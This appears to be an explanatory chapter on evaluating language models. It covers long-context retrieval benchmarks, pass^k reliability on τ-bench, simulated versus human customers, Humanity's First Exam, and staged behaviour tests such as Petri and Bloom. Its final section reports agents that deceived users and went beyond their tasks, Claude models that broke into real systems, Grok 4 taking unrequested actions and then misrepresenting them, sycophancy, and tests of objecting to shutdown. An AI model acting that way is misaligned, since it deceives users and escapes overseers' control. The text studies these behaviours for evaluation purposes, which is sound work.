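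A test that every model passes can hide differences between them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared standard Transformers with "linear" models, whose computation per token does not grow with the length of the input. On the simplest needle task, with inputs of about 500 tokens, all 24 configurations scored between 99.4% and 100%. On another retrieval test, with prompts of at most 2,048 tokens, the stronger Transformer beat the best linear model by about 3 points at every size.

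Some developers also train models on harder versions of the task. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on long texts made of many similar conversations, where the model has to retrieve, for example, the fourth one on a given topic. Such practice could raise scores on needle tests in general, as practice on CLadder's samples raised scores on new CLadder questions.

### Several needles, variables and word counts

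RULER made the test harder with 13 tasks. The plain needle test is the simplest, and the others are variations on the types in this table.

| Type of task | What the text contains | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Several keys | Magic numbers with different labels | The number for one label |
| Several values | Several numbers with the same label | All of those numbers |
| Several queries | Magic numbers with different labels | The numbers for several labels |
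| Variable tracking | Scattered statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 | Every variable equal to 12345 |
| Word counting | A long list of words | The words that occur most often |
| Question answering | A paragraph with the answer, among unrelated paragraphs | The answer |

In RULER's hardest task with several keys, the whole haystack consists of other needles, so the right one doesn't stand out. Variable tracking stands in for following one person through a document that calls her "Dr Shah", then "the surgeon", then "she". Word counting stands in for summarising because both draw on information spread throughout the text.

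These tasks also show how a model fails. Hsieh and colleagues examined Yi-34B, an open model with a claimed window of 200,000 tokens. When other needles filled a text of 256,000 tokens, its accuracy dropped by about 40 points, and it often returned a number that appeared near the right one in the text. On one word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example in the prompt.

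Hsieh and colleagues did not test whether variable tracking predicts how well a model follows characters in a real document, or whether word counting predicts how well it summarizes. They say they lacked realistic long tasks that were easy to score, and recommend RULER as a convenient check rather than a substitute for realistic tests.

### The length a model can really use

RULER defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which its average score over the 13 tasks stays above 85.6%. That was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. The researchers tested 17 models at six lengths, with 500 items per task at each length. Developers claimed that all 17 could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten scored above the threshold at that length.

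The table shows five of them, with lengths in thousands of tokens (K).

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4K | At 32K | At 64K | At 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000K | over 128K | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9% | 94.1% | 79.8% | 53.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64K | 32K | 95.6% | 90.9% | 84.7% | 31.7% |
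| LWM 7B | 1,000K | under 4K | 82.3% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 65.0% |

The effective length depends heavily on the threshold. Mixtral missed the threshold by 0.9 points at 64,000 tokens, and with a threshold of 84% its effective length would have matched its claimed length. A version of Llama 3 70B from the company Gradient missed by 0.2 points at 32,000 tokens, which halved its effective length even though the gap was smaller than the sampling error of about 0.4 points. The measure can also mislead someone who needs very long inputs. LWM has the shortest effective length in the table, but it beat Qwen2 72B by 11 points at 128,000 tokens.

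### Removing the shared words

*NoLiMa* (2025) introduces a needle test in which the question and the needle have almost no words in common. In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version of the question replaces Dresden with the German state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

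The benchmark defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its score on short texts. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts, so its threshold was 84.4%. Its effective length was 8,000 tokens, and its score fell to 69.7% at 32,000. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.3% on short texts to 42.7% at 32,000 tokens. The same Llama model scored 99.6% at that length on HELMET's synthetic retrieval tasks, where the question repeats the exact label.

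NoLiMa also tested Llama 3.3 70B on questions that did share words with the needle, and most of the loss disappeared. The model therefore struggled because it had to find a sentence in a long text by its meaning, not because of length alone.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B answered almost every question correctly on short texts, so ambiguous questions or a need for obscure knowledge can't explain most of their drops in accuracy on longer texts.

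This defence works less well for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000, while its accuracy on a question-answering task fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The model was already failing most NoLiMa questions at 4,000 tokens, perhaps because it didn't know the facts that link each question to its needle.

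### HELMET's comparison with realistic tasks

HELMET has one category of synthetic retrieval tasks and six that are closer to what people use long inputs for:

- answering questions from passages that a search system has retrieved
- answering questions and citing the passages that support each sentence
- ranking passages by how relevant they are to a query
- learning to classify short texts from a very large number of examples in the prompt
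- answering questions about novels, and about film scripts
- summarising novels and legal cases

Yen and colleagues tested 59 models. For 35 of them, all trained to follow instructions, they compared the rankings on synthetic and realistic tasks at 128,000 tokens. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the formula is:

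ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. The six leading models that Yen and colleagues ran on several benchmarks are a small example.

| Model | Needle test | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.3% | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 80.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 86.6 | 50.7 |
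| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 75.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 81.3 | 47.0 |

On RULER these models come 1st, 6th, 4th, 2nd, 5th and 3rd. The differences from their HELMET positions are 0, 4, 1, 2, 0 and 3, and the squares of these add up to 30. The rank correlation is therefore ρ = 1 − 180/210 ≈ 0.14, so RULER poorly predicts how these six rank on HELMET. The plain needle test is an even worse predictor, since five of the models are tied on it.

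### Which tasks predicted which

The correlations were higher across all 35 models, which differ much more in ability than these six.

| Task | How well it predicted the realistic tasks |
|---|---|
| Plain needle test | Weakly, with no correlation above 0.8 |
| RULER average | Somewhat better, but every correlation was below 0.85 |
| One needle among a few others, in unrelated essays | Less well than when other needles fill the text |
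| One needle in a text full of other needles | Relatively well for a synthetic task |
| Looking up one entry in a long list of random codes | Relatively well for a synthetic task |
| HotpotQA questions with retrieved passages | Consistently better than the synthetic tasks |

No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8. The plain needle test correlated poorly partly because most models scored close to either 100% or zero, which made them hard to rank. Filling the text with other needles spread the scores out.

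The best quick proxy was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia passages. For example, asking which of two directors was born first might require a passage about each. Yen and colleagues fill the rest of the input with passages that a search system rates as relevant but that don't contain the answer. Scores on this task rose almost linearly with scores on questions about novels. A program can score the task by checking whether the answer appears in the model's output, whereas scoring a summary requires another language model as a judge. The researchers recommend such tasks for quick checks during development, and the full range of categories for a proper evaluation.

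HotpotQA is partly synthetic in this form. People wrote the questions and the passages, but a program assembles each long input and can make it any length. RULER also contains HotpotQA questions, but it surrounds the right passages with random ones from the same dataset. *UNREAL* (2026) found with NoLiMa that, when the passage with the answer was always present, retrieved distractors lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number of distractors grew.

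Performance on two kinds of realistic task, citing sources and learning from examples, was hard to predict because it had little correlation with performance in the other categories. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 91.2% on synthetic retrieval at 128,000 tokens but only 28.1% on learning from examples, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.9%.

People sometimes overstate these results. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) cites HELMET as documenting that synthetic tests are "not predictive" of performance on real tasks. Yen and colleagues claim only that such tests don't predict it reliably, and a correlation just under 0.85 would still be useful for a first selection of models. With 35 models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.9, so small differences between tasks may be due to chance.

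HotpotQA's advantage may also come partly from its format, since it and the questions about novels both ask for short factual answers. Yen and colleagues chose HELMET's synthetic tasks because they correlated well with the realistic ones, then used the same kind of correlation to confirm the choice. It would be fairer to test the correlation on models that weren't used to select the tasks.

### Comparisons from 2026

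More recent studies, with narrower comparisons than HELMET's, also find that a perfect needle score can hide large differences. *CoPE* (2026) compared several methods of adapting a model to long inputs. All of them scored almost perfectly on two of RULER's needle tasks from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, but they differed significantly on real-world tasks. On another synthetic task, finding numbers in a long list, every method scored about 35% at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

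*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, as it trained on long texts. Its needle score was close to the maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% after 50 billion. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. For a one-token answer with probability p, perplexity is 1/p. Two models that give the right token probabilities of 60% and 99% would both normally answer correctly, but their perplexities are 1.67 and 1.01. Perplexity on the needle task correlated much better than the needle score with the model's later results on other benchmarks. Evaluators can therefore learn more from an easy item if they can see the model's probabilities.

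These experiments compare versions of a model, or training methods, on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. They don't show whether HELMET's correlations still hold across the strongest models of 2026, or for inputs of a million tokens. Harder synthetic tasks can still expose weaknesses. *Beyond Reward Engineering* describes the plain needle test as largely saturated on recent models, but cites earlier studies in which retrieval got much worse when the relevant information was plentiful and scattered across the text.

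### What a failure can reveal

Even an easy test can be useful when a model fails it. If a model can't find one plainly worded sentence in a contract, it can't be relied on to find two clauses that contradict each other. A model that passes the test may still be unable to compare the clauses after finding them.

HELMET's results at 128,000 tokens include cases that support this argument and one that complicates it.

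| Model | Needle test | Questions with retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Citing sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0% | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both passed the needle test, although Llama could hardly cite sources at all. Qwen2 57B failed it and also did very badly on the realistic tasks. Its developers had trained it on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and relied on a mathematical adjustment for longer ones, so the needle test correctly showed that the inputs were too long for the model.

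Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same needle score as Qwen2 57B, but it was the best of the four at answering from retrieved passages and at ranking. HELMET elsewhere gives its needle score as 45.3%, which is still a clear failure. Gemini probably scored low because it often didn't attempt an answer. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reports that Gemini often refused or failed to answer when Jamba's developers tried to reproduce its high RULER scores. They suspected that an update had changed the model's behaviour since Hsieh and colleagues tested a preview version.

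Gemini 1.5 Pro alone has a large effect on the comparison of six models. If it had kept the 94.4% that Hsieh and colleagues measured at 128,000 tokens, the correlation between RULER and HELMET would be 0.66 instead of 0.14. Some of the apparent weakness of synthetic tests may therefore come from counting refusals as failed retrieval. An evaluator can check for this by reading the failed responses.

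Even a real retrieval failure matters only for tasks that need precise retrieval. Mistral-Nemo scored 14.6% on HELMET's synthetic retrieval tasks at 128,000 tokens but 84.0% on learning to classify texts from examples. The examples come in rounds, each containing every category once, so a model that used only the last few rounds would still have seen every category.

Needle tests can still distinguish between models at the longest lengths. *MSA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Next-80B was nearly perfect up to 128,000 tokens but found only 80.8% of needles at 1 million. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes needle tests at that length alongside more realistic benchmarks. A law firm that wanted to search a million tokens of contracts could start with a needle test, which is cheap to run and would rule out a model that misses one plain sentence in five. The firm would still have to test the remaining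 models on its own contracts, using questions whose answers its lawyers already know.

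## Repeated attempts and simulated customers: τ-bench and Humanity's First Exam

A law firm that asks a model the same question about a contract twice may get a right answer the first time and a wrong one the second. Average accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. Evaluators measure this by giving the model each item several times. If the task involves talking to a customer, a second language model can play the customer, which makes the conversation easy to repeat.

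### The chance of succeeding every time

Suppose two models take a test with 100 items. The first always solves 90 of them and solves each of the other ten 70% of the time. The second solves every item 97% of the time. Both average 97%. The evaluator then gives each item five times and gives credit only if all five answers are right:

First model: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 92%

Second model: 0.97⁵ ≈ 86%

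*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service. It is the chance of succeeding on all k attempts at an item, averaged over the items. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run tests to find the attempt that works, but an airline can't book a passenger's flight several times and keep the best result.

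If a model succeeds on c of n attempts at an item, the estimates for that item are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If a model succeeds on six of eight attempts, there are 28 possible pairs of attempts. Both succeed in 15 of these pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 15/28 ≈ 54% and pass@2 is 27/28 ≈ 96%.

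If a model's average accuracy is p, its pass^k lies between p^k and p. It equals p^k when the model is equally likely to solve every item, and p when the model always solves some items and never solves the rest. The difference between average accuracy and pass^k tends to be largest for middling models, because weak models rarely succeed even once and strong models rarely fail. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on programming tasks, with a difference of up to 17.8 percentage points.

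Measuring very high reliability takes many runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues) discusses uses where a success rate of 99.9% would be unacceptable and 99.999% might be enough. An evaluator who sees no failures in n independent runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 runs would therefore take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The answer key has to be just as reliable. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports that wrong answers in benchmark keys are common enough to hide models' remaining failures.

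### How τ-bench simulates a customer

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that develops customer-service agents. The original version has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. It has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them.

In the first version, GPT-4 played the customer, following instructions that the agent couldn't see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent therefore has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, tell her both figures, and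 return the bottle.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, so the same scoring rule works however the conversation is worded. But some mistakes don't affect the database. For example, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, and an agent that skipped this step would still pass.

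This kind of scoring requires instructions that allow only one outcome. If Mei's instructions didn't specify which saving she preferred, the simulated customer might choose differently each time. The researchers wrote each task by hand, ran it with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, and revised the instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved. They used GPT-4 to write the code that filled the databases with customers, orders and reservations.

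### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35% of its airline tasks on a single attempt. Its chance of solving a retail task eight times in a row was about 25%. This was a poor result for a system meant to deal with the public, but far better than the 0.61⁸ ≈ 2% expected if every task had the same 61% chance of success. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

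Sierra introduced τ²-bench in June 2025. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support. A separate extension, τ-trait, gives the simulated customers different personalities. According to *CAST* (2026), τ-trait has 218 tasks, including some in telehealth. In March 2026, Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, which added voice calls and tasks that require searching a company's internal documents. It also corrected faults that users had found in the older tasks.

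The best text models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved about 85% of the tasks used in Sierra's *τ-voice*. The best score by a voice agent rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports a best score of only about 37% on the document-search tasks, which are set in a bank. Stronger models have come out since.

All these 2026 figures are for single attempts. A model that averages 85% could solve anywhere from 27% to 85% of tasks eight times in a row, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. A company choosing an agent would also need the pass^k figure.

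### People in place of the simulated customer

A simulated customer is useful only if an agent that serves it well also serves people well. Two studies from 2026 tested this by having people play the customer with the same instructions, agent and scoring.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first varied only the model that played the customer, on all 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A better model may state the customer's request more clearly, but the researchers note that Sonnet 4.5 might also have been trained on τ-bench tasks.

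The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks. To choose these tasks, the researchers had run GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each task, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

To compare people with simulated customers, they calculated a calibration error:

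calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of conversations with people that were at that level. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants.

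| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

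Among the younger participants, the simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers and 50.6% of Standard American English speakers, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences in the agent's success rate between countries were not statistically significant. The 18 tasks had a simulated success rate of 50% by design, close to the 46.2% for Indian participants, but only because the simulation overestimated success on some tasks and underestimated it on others, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

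The calibration errors are probably too high for every group, because the researchers appear to have used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to measure simulated success. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the agent could probably solve some of the tasks in the 0% level occasionally. Success on those tasks would rise in new runs even with the same simulated customer. Repeating the simulation on the chosen tasks would remove this problem. Reusing the runs can't explain the differences between groups of people, since they all drew on the same tasks.

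### Customers who make the agent's job easier

The second study was larger. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people act as customers in all 165 of the original tasks, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. With about 500 human conversations, the standard error of the human figure is roughly two points, so chance can't explain a 14-point difference.

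The conversations suggest why. The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues counted these features with word lists and text patterns, so the figures are approximate. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were about twice as polite as people and asked questions roughly twice as often. A simulated customer may open with a full name, email address, order number and date, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. People also got angry, while simulated customers usually made another polite request. An agent that has only dealt with simulated customers has had little practice getting information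 from an impatient one.

Making the simulator more lifelike was difficult. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell and it predicted the agent's success less well. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did no better. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, probably because the models were bad at following the task's instructions. Another option is to start from observed behaviour. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) first studied people using shopping assistants and then simulated those users.

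The human results have a weakness too, because the participants were acting. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with participants and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone in 62.2% and 40.0% of them, respectively. If a participant forgets to request an exchange, the agent fails because the final database is wrong, but a real customer who doesn't ask for an exchange probably doesn't want one. Some of the drop in success with people may therefore come from participants misreading or forgetting their instructions, and that part is weak evidence of how the agent would do with real customers.

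Neither study shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. If a simulator raised every agent's score by 14 points, a company could still use it to choose the best agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking.

### When the checker is wrong

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. People judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and in 67% of those it had marked as passes. The official result therefore barely predicted whether the customer was satisfied. This doesn't prove the scoring wrong, because customers can't see the database. If the agent says it has issued a refund, the customer will probably be satisfied even if it hasn't.

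A reviewer who can see everything the agent did is better able to judge. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recorded agent runs on browser or desktop tasks, all of which a program had marked as failed. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

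The reviewers found that 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault. In 16 runs the agent completed the task but the program rejected its work, and in seven the task was impossible or the environment had broken down.

| Benchmark | Setting | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Websites | 23 | 5 | 0 |
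| VisualWebArena | Websites with images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

AssistantBench depends on the live web, where search engines stop working or require visitors to prove they are human. Evaluators who build their own environment avoid that problem, but they can still create an impossible task. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery. Evaluators can also overlook a valid solution. WebArena scored an agent as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts it had to find.

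WorkArena checks records in a database, much as τ-bench does, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in the 24 runs they audited. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if 10% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time. The audit also covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often a checking program passes bad work, such as a return that the customer never confirmed.

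At the audit's overall rate, an agent that fails 40 of 100 tasks would have about six failures that weren't its fault. Such errors are especially damaging to pass^k because a program that rejects the only sensible solution will do so on every attempt, and even a perfectly consistent agent gets no credit. As agents improve, faulty items make up a growing share of the remaining failures, as they did in SWE-bench Verified.

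### Humanity's First Exam

A long conversation gives an agent many chances to go wrong, so a failure on τ-bench may not be good evidence of how it handles simpler requests. Researchers at Google tested consistency on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 such questions, released in November 2026. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

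The researchers collected simple mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media. They used these to draw up a list of basic abilities, such as counting objects and following formatting rules, and then wrote new questions for each ability. A question had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models (two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5) also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

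The final set of Humanity's First Exam has 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, much as GSM-Symbolic did with maths problems. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested models on groups of prompts that differed slightly but had the same kind of purpose. In Humanity's First Exam, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in total. It can't search the web or run code.

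The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the family measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on families, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Astra's family score is lower than its single-try score but much higher than it would have been if its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question. In that case, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of families. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in a small number of families, like those of the first model in the example with 100 items. This helps a user who can find out which kinds of question to avoid.

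Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the exam has 316 image questions and 228 text questions, so images would produce about 58% of the errors if both kinds were equally hard. The models therefore made errors on image questions at about twice the rate of text questions, or more. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

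### Choosing questions that a model has failed

Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure how often a model fails on simple questions in general, because its authors looked for questions that models get wrong. Suppose people ask a model 10,000 simple questions. It always gets 9,900 of them right, and it gets each of the other 100 right 80% of the time. Its accuracy in use is 99.8%, but it would score 80% on a test of only those 100 questions.

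The filter in Humanity's First Exam was weaker than this, since a single mistake was enough for a question to qualify. If each of the five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Many questions could have qualified because of an occasional mistake. The researchers could estimate the filter's effect by comparing scores on the original questions with scores on the variations, provided they didn't choose the variations in the same way.

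The filter may also favour some companies. Four of the five models used to choose the questions came from Google and Anthropic, and one came from OpenAI. The exam may therefore contain more questions that are especially hard for Gemini and Claude models. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this would help OpenAI, whose models took the top two places on single tries. Measuring this advantage would require knowing which models failed each question. A ranking that used only the questions GPT-5.5 had failed would be a useful comparison.

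Other benchmarks filter questions more strictly. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that inspired the name of Humanity's First Exam, excluded any question that a leading model could answer. Its early scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o, were therefore low by design, as the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains. *SciDocBench* (2026), a test on scientific documents, removed only questions that all four of its screening models answered correctly.

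Any filter that keeps the questions models fail also collects faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and models fail those 20 and 98 of the sound ones. Only 2% of the drafts are faulty, but 17% of the questions that pass the filter are. To guard against this, SciDocBench rechecks the evidence and the answer whenever every model fails. In Humanity's First Exam, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly.

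Faisal reports that those raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' 96% to 98%. The raters didn't have to answer four versions of each question four times, so nobody knows whether a person would do better than the models' 86% on the family measure.

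## Staged scenarios for testing how models behave

Besides asking questions that have right answers, evaluators test conduct, such as whether a model lies to users, flatters them or cheats on tasks. They stage most of these tests because real cases are hard to collect and because they can't let a model defraud real people to find out whether it would. The evaluation group METR keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It lists 44 so far, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond the task. Other cases are probably in private conversations that only the developer can search.

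Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, largely from the company's own tests and training, for signs that a Claude model had reached the internet. Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found four cases in which a model had broken into real systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about. These results don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because most of the other models probably had no internet connection, and four cases are too few to compare models.

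### Questionnaires written by a model

Early model-written tests of behavior were questionnaires. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write questions to reveal a given trait, such as whether the tested model would object to being shut down. The tested model chose from fixed answers, so a program could score it. The researchers generated 154 sets of questions, and people who checked them agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's opinions, which is called sycophancy.

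A questionnaire is easy to run, but it records only a model's description of its own behavior. Someone who says they would never read a colleague's email may still read one left open on a screen. To find out what a model does, evaluators have to put it in a situation where it can act.

### How Petri and Bloom stage a situation

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for running staged scenarios, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a short description of a situation. An "auditor" model then plays the users and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. In one situation, the tested model receives private information that could clear someone of blame. The version in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 descriptions. Two auditors ran each one and three judges scored every transcript,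 giving 1,086 sets of scores for each tested model.

Petri is for exploring how a model behaves in general. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a companion tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and works out what the test should measure.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, including who the user is and which tools are available.
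3. It plays out each scenario with the tested model, adapting to the replies as it goes.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

One of Bloom's tests checks whether a model encourages delusions. A user might claim to communicate telepathically with a pet, and the tested model can either go along with this or gently disagree. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

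The scenarios are written to provoke the behaviour, so an elicitation rate of 20% doesn't mean the model would encourage one in five deluded users. Petri's developers similarly warn that its absolute scores depend on how many of the situations could bring out a behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Comparisons between models are more useful than absolute scores.

Anthropic published a comparison of models with Petri 2.0 in January 2026, using the same 181 situations for each. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with similar results, and rarely helped with misuse or deceived users. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. It would take an action nobody had requested, then misrepresent it when the user asked. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the three judges and may have been lenient with its own transcripts.

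### Checks on the judge and the scenarios

Language models can misjudge a transcript, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (95% interval roughly 0.74 to 0.93), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most at the two ends of the scale, where agreement matters more for the elicitation rate than it does in the middle. The comparison probably favours the two Claude models, because the researchers had improved the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

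They also tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour they knew was there. They gave a Claude model hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering users or becoming increasingly peppy during a conversation. Bloom then ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and the scores clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often.

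This was a fairly easy test. The quirks came from instructions rather than training, and the researchers used the same description of each quirk to instruct the altered model and to tell Bloom what to look for. A habit picked up in training might appear only in unusual circumstances, and the model's developers might not know how to describe it.

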